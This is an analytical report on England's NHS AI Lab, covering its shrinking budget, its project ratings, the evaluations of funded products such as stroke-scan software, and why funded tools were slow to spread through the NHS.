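# The NHS AI Lab: its record, its critics and its influence

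## What the Lab was set up to do, and how its budget shrank

The NHS AI Lab ("the Lab") was a national programme to speed the safe adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) in health and social care in England. The UK government announced it on 8 August 2019 with £250 million, and it closed in 2025. Most of its money went in awards to start-ups and research teams developing or testing AI products for the National Health Service (NHS), the publicly funded health system. A smaller part went on ethics, regulation, medical imaging and staff skills. The budget later shrank to around £140 million, though published sources disagree about the exact sum.

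### Aims and parts

Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, made the announcement. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary announces £250 million investment in artificial intelligence* lists eight things the Lab "could" do, without giving a number or a deadline for any of them. Several are clinical: quicker results from mammograms and brain scans, earlier identification of people at risk of heart disease or dementia, and warnings of complications after surgery. Others concern the running of the service, such as forecasting the need for beds and drugs or automating paperwork. The Lab could also train NHS staff to use AI and inspect algorithms the NHS already used, to make them safer and fairer.

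The Lab began in NHSX, a new national unit for digitising health and care, which ran it with the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a partnership that tries to get promising innovations to patients sooner. In a blog post on launch day, NHSX (2019) was franker than the ministers about the starting point, writing that most AI in health care amounted to "at best, proofs of concept working in small-scale highly-constrained environments". Simon Stevens, the chief executive of NHS England (the body that runs the health service day to day), said in the official announcement that "carefully targeted AI is now ready for practical application". Both statements could be true, since a product can be ready for use and still be used almost nowhere, and the Lab's job was to change that.

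NHSX promised to favour tools that would give staff more time with patients. Any company working with the Lab would have to follow the government's code of conduct for data-driven health technology. NHSX also planned for a network of clinicians, patient representatives, regulators, data ethicists and other experts to oversee the work.

A month after the launch, Steventon, Deeny and colleagues welcomed the money in *New AI laboratory for the NHS*, an editorial from the Health Foundation, an independent charity. But they warned that evaluators might not be able to gather the data they needed quickly enough. They also warned that even after a tool worked in one place, redesigning care around it elsewhere would take people, and the NHS was short of 100,000 staff.

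NHS England later took over the Lab from NHSX, while the Department of Health and Social Care remained the sponsoring ministry. By 2024 the official aims no longer mentioned specific diseases and focused on adoption. The department's contract for an outside evaluation, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), set out three objectives: to speed up the deployment of the most promising technologies, to align AI strategy across health and care, and to produce the evidence and clear pathways that would help remove barriers to adoption.

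Its main parts were these:

- The Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award (the AI Award) funded products in four phases which, as NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* sets out, ran from design and feasibility testing, through clinical validation and a first real-world deployment, to use at several sites with an evaluation (Phase 4).
- The imaging programme worked on an easier route for hospitals to buy and use AI that reads scans; the Lab also paid for a national database of chest images from Covid-19 patients.
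- The ethics programme funded research and practical trials, with a focus on the health inequalities that AI might create.
- The policy and regulation programme aimed at a joined-up advice and approval service, and at better monitoring of products already on the market.
- Skunkworks ran short proof-of-concept projects, and had completed 20 of them when it closed in 2022.
- Skills work had no separate line in the 2024 contract, which gave the AI Award the task of building AI skills in the workforce, but the Lab also shared staff with Health Education England, then the NHS training body, and Nix, Onisiforou and Painter wrote a joint report for the two on healthcare workers' confidence in AI.

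### Following the money

The Lab's budget is hard to pin down because different bodies gave figures for slightly different things. The Department of Health and Social Care reported on the Lab each year as part of the Government Major Projects Portfolio, the government's list of its most complex and costly projects. The list gives each project's whole-life cost, which is the total it is expected to cost from start to finish. The department's two relevant editions are *DHSC Government Major Project Portfolio data, March 2021* (2021) and *DHSC Government Major Projects Portfolio Data March 2024* (2025). NHS England gave its own total to the trade outlet Digital Health News, which published it in *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024).

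Two more figures come from the University of Edinburgh, which led the independent evaluation of the Lab. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026) gives one. The other is on a news page from the university's Usher Institute, *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab*, even though Cresswell led the evaluation from that institute.

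| Date | Amount | What it describes | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | £250 million | Investment announced | Department of Health and Social Care |
| March 2021 | £185.5 million | Whole-life cost | Department of Health and Social Care |
| March 2024 | £160 million | Whole-life cost, the same as in March 2023 | Department of Health and Social Care |
| May 2024 | £139 million | Total budget, including £14.5 million for 2024/25 | NHS England, to Digital Health News |
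| March 2026 | £143.5 million | Funding, 2019 to 2024 | Cresswell and Williams |
| Undated | £170 million | Funding at the 2019 launch | Usher Institute |

By March 2021 the ministry expected the Lab to cost £185.5 million, £64.5 million less than the £250 million announced. That difference was more than half of the eventual £111 million gap, but it never appeared as a cut, since the ministry described the £185.5 million as costs that "remain as planned". Perhaps officials never asked for the full £250 million in the business case, or perhaps ministers had counted spending outside the programme; no source explains it. The ministry's figures do not fit well with the usual account of one large cut. Arden & GEM, the NHS support unit that worked on the evaluation's health economics, gives that account on its website, where it says the initial £250 million was "later revised to £143.5m following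 a spending review". The government's National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, still gave the Lab's funding as £250 million, in a passage that Cresswell and Williams reproduce.

The cut from £185.5 million to £160 million is the only one with an official explanation. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed it to "Departmental funding re-prioritisation (Spending Review)". In a spending review, the Treasury sets ministries' budgets for the years ahead. The department did not name the year of the review, but the cut came between March 2021 and March 2023, which suggests the 2021 review.

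There is no explanation for the drop from £160 million to £139 million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the portfolio's whole-life costs can include money from outside government. Some totals may also include the AI Deployment Fund while others omit it. In 2024 the ministry treated the fund as one of the Lab's sub-programmes but left a different team to deliver and evaluate it. The small difference of £4.5 million between NHS England's figure and the evaluators' is also unexplained. The £170 million figure matches no other and is probably best ignored. A sensible range for the Lab's final budget is £139 million to £143.5 million, though these figures are not audited totals of money spent.

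The money also came slowly, although Hancock had spoken of an "immediate, multimillion pound cash injection". The ministry forecast spending of £17.4 million in 2020/21, the Lab's first financial year as a formal project. The figure for 2023/24 was £28 million.

Most of the £139 million went through the AI Award. Digital Health News reported that the award gave £113 million, about four-fifths of the total, to 83 projects over three rounds between 2020 and 2023. Official figures differ. The Department of Health and Social Care's evaluation contract gave figures of "over £102m" invested and £123 million committed, across 86 projects, while a minister's parliamentary answer of April 2025, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), gave £113 million for 86 technologies. Different cut-off dates, and the difference between promising money and paying it, would explain most of these discrepancies.

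The Award's planned share of the budget was smaller at first. According to *Innovation Pathways in the NHS*, a review of the routes by which new products reach the health service, £140 million of the original £250 million was for the Award, over three years. That would have left £110 million for everything else. Subtracting the same £140 million from the March 2021 cost leaves only £45.5 million, and subtracting £113 million from the final £139 million leaves £26 million. No official breakdown confirms these remainders, and the £250 million may never have been a real budget. Still, the figures suggest that the Lab was mainly a grant scheme from its first full plan onwards, and that the ethics, regulation, imaging and skills work had to share much less money than the announcement implied.

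### The criticism of the cut

When the £139 million figure came out, Pritesh Mistry of the King's Fund, an independent health think tank, told Digital Health News that a cut was "obviously going to have implications" for bringing AI into the NHS. Mistry also complained more generally that too much NHS technology funding is short-term. Mistry thought a body like the Lab could help put skills and expertise into parts of the system, but that expertise still had to grow throughout it.

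The ministry explained the cut as a matter of priorities, without criticising the Lab's performance. In the same article, NHS England's spokesperson did not address the cut, but pointed to strokes treated earlier and to patients who could learn their personal risk of a heart attack.

How much harm the cut did is unknown. Mistry was making a prediction, and there is no published list of the projects that the Lab dropped or never started. Skunkworks closed in 2022, but no evidence links the closure to the spending review. The complaint about short-term funding has firmer support. Cresswell and Williams compared the Lab with two earlier national NHS technology programmes, drawing on 15 years of interviews and documents, and found that all three suffered from year-by-year budgets and decision makers who preferred funding something new to extending something old.

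### Dates and delivery ratings

The Lab was first scheduled to run for three years but ran for nearly five, on little more than half of the announced money. It formally started on 1 July 2020, almost a year after the announcement, which is why some sources date it from 2019 and others from 2020. By March 2021 the ministry planned to extend it to four years, ending on 31 March 2024. On that date, a business case for another 12 months, to finish delivery and evaluation, was still going through approvals. The extension was evidently granted, since NHS AI Lab's *Case studies* page gives the programme's dates as 2020 to 2025, and an NHS England official quoted in Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025) called it a "five-year government major programme".

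Major projects also get a colour rating for how likely they are to succeed. The Lab was rated Amber/Green in March 2021, the second-best of five grades, then Amber in 2023 and again in March 2024. HTN's *“Major issues” with frontline digitisation programme and GP IT Futures programme* defines Amber as meaning that delivery looks feasible but significant issues need management attention. Three of the ministry's eight major projects were rated Red in 2023, so the Lab's Amber compared reasonably well.

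The ratings do not support reading this as a decline. The 2021 grade came from the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, the central government body that oversaw major projects, on a five-point scale. The authority then moved to three colours, which eliminated Amber/Green. Its *Annual Report on Major Projects 2021-22* (2022) shows that most of the 29 projects across government that had held that grade were Amber a year later (16), while seven were Green, one was Red and five had left the list. The 2024 grade came from the Lab's own senior responsible owner, the official accountable for delivering it, and the column for the central authority's view reads "Not set".

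In the 2024 entry, the Department of Health and Social Care justified the Lab's Amber rating partly by progress on the recommendations of the Lab's latest "Assurance Action Plan Review". The Infrastructure and Projects Authority had said in 2022 that it now carried out reviews of this kind only in response to a red rating. If that rule still held, outside reviewers had at some point rated the Lab red. This is a guess from two documents, as no published rating is red and the rule may have changed. The rest of the commentary does describe problems: staff turnover, which managers were trying to contain by extending contracts, and a budgeted benefits figure of £0 while an evaluation was pending.

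### Who checked the Lab

Parliament has two main bodies to check whether public money was well spent. The National Audit Office audits central government, and the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, takes up its findings. No report by either on the Lab itself has come to light, perhaps partly because the Lab was so small. The National Audit Office's *Department of Health & Social Care 2024-25* (2026) gives the ministry's net spending for the year as £205 billion, and the Lab's £14.5 million is equivalent to less than 0.01% of that.

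Members of Parliament asked about AI in the NHS, and ministers cited the Award in reply. Baroness Merron repeated the £113 million figure to the House of Lords in July 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025). UK Parliament has also published the hearings of a later inquiry into innovation across the health service, which used AI as one of its two example technologies.

That left the government to commission its own scrutiny. A review in October 2023 recommended a formal evaluation of the whole programme, including its value for money. The ministry hired the University of Edinburgh to do it, under a contract that required the Lab's own team to sign off the evaluators' reports.

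## What the evaluations showed about benefits and value for money

Independent teams studied the benefits of 13 mature AI Award products, with some teams taking two or three, and the University of Edinburgh then evaluated the whole programme (the Edinburgh evaluation). The product studies gave one fairly strong result, for software that reads the brain scans of stroke patients, and some weaker ones. The Edinburgh team reported large estimated savings for a few products, but its summaries give no figure for the return on the Lab as a whole, in large part because measurements from before the AI was introduced were missing.

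### Testing the products

Phase 4 was the AI Award's most mature stage. Its evaluations were for the organisations that decide what the health service buys: local NHS bodies, the UK National Screening Committee, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments and devices are worth their cost.

NHS England says that where NICE was the main audience, the work began with a "MedTech Early Technical Assessment", which looked for gaps in the existing evidence for a product. The evaluators then designed their study to fill those gaps. Every study covered eight domains: safety, accuracy, effectiveness, value, fit with the sites, implementation, the feasibility of scaling up, and whether use of the product could be sustained. Evaluators also had to ask whether some groups of patients might lose out, though they did this unevenly.

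Each team had two months to refine its scope with the company and another two to produce a detailed plan. An Evaluation Advisory Group reviewed the designs and later the interim reports. Its members were experts in patient involvement and people from NICE, the screening committee and universities. The group's terms of reference and membership list can be viewed only with a login, according to NHS England's *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award*.

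Evaluators planned only two of the 13 studies as randomised trials. Both were cluster-randomised, meaning that whole sites, rather than individual patients, would be randomly assigned to get the product. The other 11 were pre-post studies, which compare results before and after a product arrives. This comparison can't separate the product's effect from that of anything else that changed in the meantime, so some teams added a matched site without the product.

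NHS England defends the choice of pre-post designs partly on the reasonable grounds that companies keep updating their software and a looser design can accommodate that. Another reason was that some hospitals already had the products before the awards began, so nobody could randomise them. Some projects also did not want to wait.

The award also made evaluation harder by commissioning the evaluators only after it had picked its projects. By then the companies had settled their deployment plans, which left the evaluators with less choice of sites, fewer chances to randomise and less time to collect data. Because companies led the projects, some hospitals had little capacity or motivation to take part.

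The studies were delayed further because evaluators, companies and hospitals disagreed about who could share patient data and who should anonymise it. Some teams classed their work as "service evaluation", which needs no research approval, but the data holders wanted proof of approval anyway. NHS England advises future programmes to allow at least two years. When the consultancy Unity Insights reviewed the 13 studies in early 2023, only four had interim results, and the second-round projects were still being planned or had just started. The award ended in 2024.

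One evaluation, of a tool for chest images, could not carry out its plan to compare four hospitals that used the tool with four that did not. The evaluators recruited only two hospitals, which sent fewer images than expected, and clinicians there were not using the results to guide care. The evaluators instead compared the tool's output with past clinical decisions and planned to survey 60 clinicians about how they would use it, so the cost-effectiveness model would rest partly on hypothetical answers. NHS England warns that a retrospective design of this kind may not satisfy NICE, which would mean more work later.

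### The stroke study

The best-documented product is Brainomix's e-Stroke, later called Brainomix 360 Stroke. It analyses CT scans to help doctors decide who needs a thrombectomy, a procedure that removes a clot from an artery in the brain. Only specialist centres perform thrombectomies, so other hospitals have to identify suitable patients and transfer them quickly.

*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, used national stroke audit data to compare 26 hospitals that adopted the software for the evaluation with the other 81 in England that admit stroke patients. It compared the 14 months before the software was introduced with the 14 months after.

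| Hospitals | Thrombectomy rate, Jan 2019 to Feb 2020 | Thrombectomy rate, Jan 2022 to Feb 2023 | Share using stroke AI at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 evaluation hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% | 100% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% | 69% |

NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) leads with the doubling of thrombectomy rates at the evaluation sites. Rates at other hospitals also rose, by 62.5%. The odds of a thrombectomy grew 24% more at the evaluation hospitals than at the others (95% confidence interval 8% to 43%).

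By a rough calculation from the patient counts, the 26 hospitals would have performed about 363 thrombectomies in the later period at their old rate. They performed 751, so a simple before-and-after study would credit the software with about 388 extra procedures. If their rate had grown in the same proportion as other hospitals' rates, they would have performed about 604 without the software, leaving 147 extra. If it had grown by the same number of percentage points instead, 223 would be left. Accounting for the national trend therefore removes roughly two-fifths to three-fifths of the apparent gain.

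Even this remainder could be too small or too large. Most of the comparison hospitals had some form of stroke AI by the end, up from 6% before, so if such software works, the comparison understates its effect. The comparison could also overstate it, because the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, started from a higher rate and may have been improving faster for other reasons. The Advisory Group had already asked the evaluators to check whether a rise in the interim results simply reflected the national increase. Those interim results looked better than the final ones. NeuroNews' *Report finds improved thrombectomy access at NHS hospitals using Brainomix's AI technology* gave rates of 5.7% at e-Stroke hospitals and 3.6% nationally, from the same starting point, whereas the starting points differ in the later paper.

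Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared individual patients within the evaluation hospitals. From January 2022, clinicians used the AI for 53.6% of these patients. In the analysis, 5.9% of patients assessed with AI support had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of those assessed without it. After adjustment for age, severity, hospital and other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher with AI. But clinicians may have used the software more often when they already suspected a treatable clot, and adjusting for severity would remove only part of that bias.

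NHS England adds that patients at the non-specialist hospitals left for a specialist centre 64 minutes sooner when clinicians used the AI. Patients reviewed with AI were also more likely to have a good outcome at discharge, with no increase in deaths in hospital. Oxford AHSN's *AI Award evaluation of e-Stroke interim findings* (2022) was less favourable. It reported that the average time from first scan to treatment was rising, though the evaluators thought other factors mattered too. The long-term effect on patients is unknown because the audit had six-month disability scores for only 22.6% of them, too few to use. Any saving from their later care therefore has to be estimated with a model.

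It is also hard to tell how much of the effect, if any, came from AI, because the same platform let doctors open scans remotely. A specialist who can see a scan from another hospital may well speed up a transfer without an algorithm. NHS England says that interviews with clinicians let the evaluators separate the two effects. Clinicians can say which parts of the platform they found useful, and why, but their answers can't establish how many of the 147 procedures were due to image sharing and how many to AI. That would take a comparison of hospitals with the same image sharing, some with the algorithm and some without. The published odds ratios are best read as the effect of the whole platform.

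Four of the paper's 21 authors, including the corresponding author, worked for Brainomix, although the evaluation body and clinicians independent of the company ran the analyses. Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley's *Final evaluation report of e-Stroke* (2024), as summarised on Brainomix's website, put the financial benefit at 1.25 to 1.4 times the cost of implementation and the health benefit at 1.17 to 1.35 times. The software probably helped more patients get treated, at a modest return, but it did not double the treatment rate by itself.

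### Other products

Other published results are more limited. Hajar Mozaffar, one of the Edinburgh evaluators, reports that a radiology tool changed clinical decisions in nearly 8% of cases involving lung nodules (small spots on a scan that may be cancer). In most of those cases, clinicians would probably have dismissed the finding without the tool. The changed decisions could have led to earlier cancer diagnoses or unnecessary follow-up scans, and the 8% figure doesn't measure either. An interim report on an AI tool for CT scans, which NHS England does not name, found that the tool was likely to make junior radiologists more confident but unlikely to help senior ones.

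A team at King's College London evaluated several of the award's tools. *Lessons From the NHS AI Awards*, a November 2025 conference abstract by Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, reports that many performed strongly by themselves but often ran into problems in hospitals, for example because they did not suit local circumstances or created extra work that staff could not sustain. The abstract gives no figures and does not link these problems to particular products. NHS England says that some evaluators measured a different accuracy from the one the company had reported, but it does not give the size or direction of the differences.

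Nor can anyone simply add up the economic results. Across the 13 studies, evaluators used five kinds of economic analysis. Five looked at the effect on budgets, four at cost-effectiveness, three at costs against benefits in money, three at costs against quality of life, and one listed costs and consequences side by side. (Some studies evidently used more than one.)

### The Edinburgh evaluation

NHS England commissioned the programme-wide study in March 2024, and the University of Edinburgh published the report on 29 April 2025 (Digital Health News). The tender, *AI Lab Evaluation Services* (Find Tender), was for an "independent, external evaluation" of how the Lab had worked, whether it had met its objectives, and how its costs compared with its outcomes. The contract was worth £473,937.73 (Contracts Finder, 2024), about a third of one per cent of what the Lab cost.

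The team worked from March to December 2024. It reviewed 1,021 documents, interviewed 85 people and observed 12 meetings and workshops, according to NHS Arden & GEM's *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab*. Cresswell and Williams list the interviewees as 22 NHS England staff, 15 academics, 14 suppliers, eight officials from the Department of Health and Social Care, six former Lab staff, three regulators and 17 others. So 36 of the 85, or 42%, worked for the two sponsoring bodies or had worked for the Lab. The list has no separate category for patients or front-line clinicians, though some may be among the 17 others.

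The team judged value using what it called the Triple E Framework, which covers economy (what something costs), efficiency (how well it uses resources) and effectiveness (how far it achieves its goals). Arden & GEM's economists concentrated the numerical work on mature AI Award products whose benefits they could estimate "with confidence". That was reasonable given ten months and patchy data, but it means the products with figures are the ones most likely to look good.

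The Usher Institute's main verdict was favourable. It reported "significant progress and learning", substantial savings and better health outcomes for some technologies, and early evidence of a return for taxpayers, but said the full value would take longer to appear. The tools spread slowly, and the team found barriers to wider adoption.

Cresswell and Taylor write in *Maximising the impact of artificial intelligence in health and care* that many of the most successful projects fixed a problem in a service without radically redesigning it, and involved clinicians who knew that service well. Other projects could not show their full benefits within five years, partly because deployment was harder than expected. They also write that the biggest benefits came from tools that transformed a service rather than automating a task. This is hard to reconcile with the success of projects that avoided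 radical redesign, and they concede that projects were often too short to show the benefits of transformation. The evidence for modest improvements to existing services therefore looks stronger.

### The £44 million saving

The most widely repeated figure concerns a single product, a diagnostic tool that helped clinicians make urgent treatment decisions. Cresswell and Taylor, who do not name the tool, give an estimated saving of over £44 million across 150,000 patients, against a project cost of £1.25 million. That works out at about £293 saved per patient, or £35 for every £1 spent.

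The saving is an estimate of costs avoided later. According to the press release text in Health Tech Digital, it comes from efficiencies in longer-term care and better outcomes for patients. So the estimate assumes that the tool changed decisions, that these changes improved recoveries, and that better recoveries reduced the need for care. It also depends on what would have happened without the tool. In the stroke study, accounting for this removed about half of the apparent gain. Neither Arden & GEM nor Cresswell and Taylor give a range for the estimate or the number of years it covers. Part of any saving on long-term care would go to councils and families rather than to the hospital paying for the software.

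But even if the tool produced only half of the saving, the return would be almost 18 to 1.

The cost is harder to accept as reported. Spread over 150,000 patients, £1.25 million is £8.33 each. The evaluators call it the cost of "the project" and do not break it down in their summaries. It may leave out hospital staff time, licence fees after the project ended, and any extra treatment the tool led to, all of which the NHS would have to pay for in a national roll-out. The return reported for the stroke software, measured against the cost of implementation, was 1.25 to 1.4, which shows how much such ratios can differ.

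Even if the £44 million figure is right, it is weak evidence about the Lab as a whole. It is less than a third of the £143.5 million that the evaluators give as the Lab's funding, and the AI Award alone supported 86 projects. It is reasonable to expect a few successes to pay for many failures in a grant scheme, so one product with a high return is good news. But judging the whole scheme's value for money also requires counting the failures and working out which products would have succeeded without the Lab's money, since hospitals were already using some of them before the awards.

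### The £0 entry and the missing baselines

In March 2024, the Department of Health and Social Care recorded the Lab's budgeted benefits as £0 because the evaluation was still pending and officials had not agreed a figure.

It is fair to criticise the lack of a figure for the value of the Lab's benefits almost five years after its launch. To calculate one, evaluators needed to know how things stood before the projects began. A manager told Cresswell and Williams that the Lab's first business case "sort of promised a lot" but did not lead to any baseline measurements. Cresswell and Taylor confirm that many projects had no baseline, which limited what the evaluation team could conclude about impact and returns and made it harder for projects to win money to expand.

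The evaluation came too late to fix this. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent mixed-methods evaluation of the NHS AI Lab* promised a study that would look forward as well as back, but Cresswell and Williams later called it "largely retrospective". Interviews in 2024 could collect people's opinions of 2020, but they could not replace waiting times that nobody had recorded. Stroke was different because a national audit was already collecting the same data from every hospital, whether or not it used AI.

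Pressure to show quick results also made benefits harder to evaluate. Cresswell and Williams found that people running large NHS technology programmes often measured inputs rather than outcomes, because outcomes took longer to appear than the programmes lasted. One policy maker interviewed about the Lab said that those asking for evidence "genuinely just want to measure something".

### How independent the evaluation was

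The Edinburgh team had several ties to the programme it was judging. NHS England paid for the work under a contract that gave the Lab's team sign-off over the reports, and an NHS support unit did the economic analysis. Mozaffar, Williams and colleagues (2026) disclose in *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence* that the Lab's leadership supplied the first list of people to interview. The university had also been one of the AI Award's evaluators, for a lung-nodule tool made by Aidence, and *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* came out of that work.

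Mozaffar and colleagues say that they reduced the risk of bias by adding interviewees through their own contacts and through recommendations, keeping the answers confidential, and collecting and analysing the data independently of the Lab. This seems to have worked reasonably well, since the evaluators wrote openly about missing baselines and projects that could not show their benefits. In their 2026 paper, Cresswell and Williams went further, arguing that the Lab lacked the central coordination of two earlier NHS programmes, and that all three started too early and ended too soon.

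These criticisms are easy to believe because the client had nothing to gain from hearing them. The savings estimates deserve more caution because an NHS unit calculated them, the products were chosen partly for having measurable benefits, and the Lab's sponsors had an interest in repeating them.

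## Why funded tools were slow to spread through the NHS

The AI Award paid companies to try out their products in NHS hospitals, but a company whose trial went well still had no clear way to sell to the NHS. Contracts, old computer systems and data-protection checks also slowed the trials. When free use of a product was due to end, some hospitals doubted they could justify paying for it. Nobody has published how many of the award's 86 products are now in routine use, so most of the evidence comes from interviews. A few kinds of tool spread widely. A later £21 million fund also brought AI for chest scans to dozens of hospital trusts (the NHS organisations that run hospitals), though well behind schedule.

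### From award to routine use

The plan was for a company to win an award, sign contracts with several hospitals and install its product. Evaluators would gather evidence for NICE, the UK National Screening Committee and commissioning bodies, which decide what to pay for as part of normal care. If those bodies were persuaded, the hospitals could start paying for the product themselves and other hospitals could follow.

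The last steps were the least clear. The Edinburgh evaluators wrote, in a passage that Digital Health News quotes, that spreading the technologies had been difficult "partly due to uncertainty surrounding procurement pathways", meaning the rules and steps for buying them. Mozaffar and colleagues, who studied 10 Phase 3 and Phase 4 projects as part of that evaluation, list 15 obstacles and trace them to four causes:

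- Funding was for separate projects, with no clear route onwards from a pilot.
- Responsibility for approving and overseeing AI was split between many bodies.
- Hospitals lacked the skills and capacity to reorganise services around a new tool.
- Suppliers could not count on a return from selling to the NHS.

They argue that these causes reinforce each other. For example, split responsibility makes the route to a sale unclear, which puts off investors. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much delay each cause produced. Interviewees also tended to stress the problems nearest to them, with suppliers talking most about returns and hospital staff about redesigning services.

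Most of the funded projects were for screening and diagnosis, and fewer were for paperwork or for allocating staff and beds. That may reflect what companies were making, since radiology accounts for about 70% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States. But this focus made adoption harder, because finding a disease sooner helps only if follow-up scans and treatment are available.

*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) includes staff accounts of this problem from five hospitals that were testing an AI tool for chest X-rays. The study has no stated link to the Lab. A radiologist at one hospital said that giving some patients a same-day CT scan just delayed other patients. Another hospital already offered same-day scans, so its staff expected little from the AI. NHS England acknowledges that some AI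 Award projects gave too little thought to how their product would fit into patients' care and what would happen at later stages.

### Popular with radiologists, hard to pay for

Veye Lung Nodules, which finds and measures lung nodules on CT scans, was popular with its users but had an uncertain future. Its maker, Aidence, won an AI Award for it in 2020. *Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* draws on interviews with 39 people in 2022, including 22 hospital staff. Radiologists found the tool easy to use because its results appeared in the system where they already viewed scans, and many thought it made them faster.

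Hospitals had trouble installing and running Aidence's tool. At one hospital, a fault between two computer systems delayed the launch by about a month. At another, the results sometimes arrived so slowly that a doctor on call would finish the report without them. Each hospital needed its own configuration, and one system upgrade made the tool perform worse. Aidence gave the hospitals a great deal of help, but the researchers doubted it could do so on a larger scale.

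Price was another obstacle. Aidence normally charged a fee per scan but waived it during the trial. An IT manager at one hospital did not know what the tool would cost after the first 12 months of funding. A radiologist at another believed that NICE would want to see an economic benefit within 12 months, and doubted that the hospital could show one. The radiologist thought the tool would be cheap compared with paying £500,000 in compensation for a missed nodule, but the researchers had no direct evidence that it reduced such claims. Senior managers had other digital projects to pay for and were wary of buying a separate product for each disease. The researchers finished their study before the free period ended, so they could not report how many hospitals went on to pay.

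Other AI Award projects had similar practical problems. NHS England describes a trust that was less able to take part because it planned to upgrade its electronic patient records during the award. It also describes hospitals that wanted the same data-sharing agreement signed again every year.

Old IT was not always an obstacle. A systems designer told Stavropoulou and colleagues that the chest X-ray tool was no more trouble than many other IT projects, because the hospital only had to record a yes or a no in an existing field in its software. The researchers could not interview two other hospitals that had pulled out before installing the tool, so the five that remained may have had an easier time than most.

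### What the companies reported

Companies give the bluntest account of the gap between piloting a tool and selling it. For *Beyond the pilot phase*, Patil and Stavropoulou (2026) interviewed 18 people at 11 companies that had won money from two national schemes for AI in the NHS. They do not name the schemes, so their results cannot be treated as findings about the AI Award, but the companies were trying to sell to the same hospitals.

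Six of the companies had received money in 2020 from the older scheme, which was meant to produce the evidence for a national roll-out. None had plans for a national roll-out by the time of the interviews, in 2024 and early 2025. Two had stopped operating in the UK. A manager at one of these said the company now concentrated on the United States, where customers would pay more. The other five had joined the newer scheme between 2021 and 2023, and it was too early to judge how they would do.

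Interviewees described trouble at nearly every step. One company needed almost a year to sign its first hospital, because the hospital and the funder wanted different things from the project. Another had to satisfy a different data-protection team at each of five trusts. These checks were apparently unreliable as well as slow. An interviewee at the first company said hospitals had sent it three times as much data as they should have.

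Hospitals also objected when they realised what they would have to pay after the pilot. One product manager said the hospitals had joined for research and could not buy the tool. Another company had expected a tariff, a set price that the NHS would pay for each use, but none was introduced.

The evidence that companies had to produce also changed. One company said it had delivered everything it agreed to, then learned that the decision makers wanted a randomised trial. AI Award companies could face the same demand, since few of the Phase 4 studies were randomised.

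When a national team helped one of the companies, the time needed to bring a hospital on board fell from several months to a few weeks. This suggests that much of the delay arose because each company and hospital had to work out the same arrangements from scratch.

But these accounts come from sellers, who have a commercial interest in blaming the NHS for not buying. Patil and Stavropoulou interviewed nobody from the hospitals or the funders, and they found some participants through personal contacts and LinkedIn. About half of the quotations come from three employees of one of the two companies that left. They also did not assess whether the products were worth the price. A hospital that turns down a tool after a trial may be making a good decision, and the company would probably still complain about the procurement system. The study is decent evidence that the route to a sale was confusing,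 but much weaker evidence that the NHS missed out on good products.

### Three programmes, similar faults

Many of these problems are older than the Lab. Cresswell and Williams compare the Lab with two earlier attempts to digitise the NHS. The National Programme for IT, which began in 2002 and cost £12.7 billion, tried to give every hospital electronic patient records. The Global Digital Exemplar programme (2017 to 2021, £302 million) paid digitally advanced hospitals to improve their systems and pass on what they learned.

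In all three, ministers promised quick results from changes that take years. Responsibilities and goals shifted as ministers and senior managers changed and the government reorganised the bodies in charge. Evaluators of successive programmes kept drawing much the same lessons, but few people applied them.

The Lab moved from NHSX to NHS England, and the Edinburgh evaluation called for strategies that could survive a change of leadership. The turnover probably did some harm, but there is little evidence of this at the Lab. Cresswell and Williams do not link the delay of any AI product to a change of leadership, and the interviewee they quote on the subject worked on the exemplar programme.

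They also find that the Lab lacked the central coordination of the other two programmes. Its work was spread across national, regional and local levels, with no delivery body to coordinate it. Yet the National Programme for IT had a powerful central body and still became notorious for delays and overspending. Cresswell and Williams explain that this body had weak links with hospitals, whereas the exemplar programme employed "engagement leads" to pass information between it and the hospitals. If they are right, a stronger central body would not have been enough for the Lab without people who worked closely with hospitals.

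For future programmes, they propose investing first in infrastructure, such as reliable networks and good data, then in learning between hospitals, and only then in innovation. Infrastructure would come first because the Lab's tools depended heavily on local systems, many of which were not good enough. The case for learning comes from the exemplar programme, where one hospital took a year to adopt what its partner had spent five years developing.

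Nobody has tested this order, because none of the three programmes followed it. Cresswell and Williams found that many of the Lab's tools could bring benefits sooner than a records system could, so making well-equipped hospitals wait for the rest would delay those benefits. They also suggest using such hospitals as test beds. The order therefore makes more sense as advice for each hospital than as a timetable for the whole country.

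The comparison draws on more than 1,000 interviews and 819 observations, but only 85 of the interviews and 12 of the observations concerned the Lab. The Lab's evaluation lasted eight months, while each of the other two lasted three years. Cresswell and Williams worked on all three evaluations and used a framework developed from the first. This helped them compare the programmes on the same terms, but it also made them more likely to find the same themes each time. They acknowledge that the evaluators influenced the programmes by giving them advice during the evaluations.

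### What can be said in the Lab's defence

The Lab formally started in July 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic had left hospitals with more urgent work than testing software. Cresswell and Williams think the pandemic worsened the Lab's coordination problems but barely affected the exemplar programme, which had almost finished. However, they also note that the pandemic pushed the NHS to adopt digital tools quickly.

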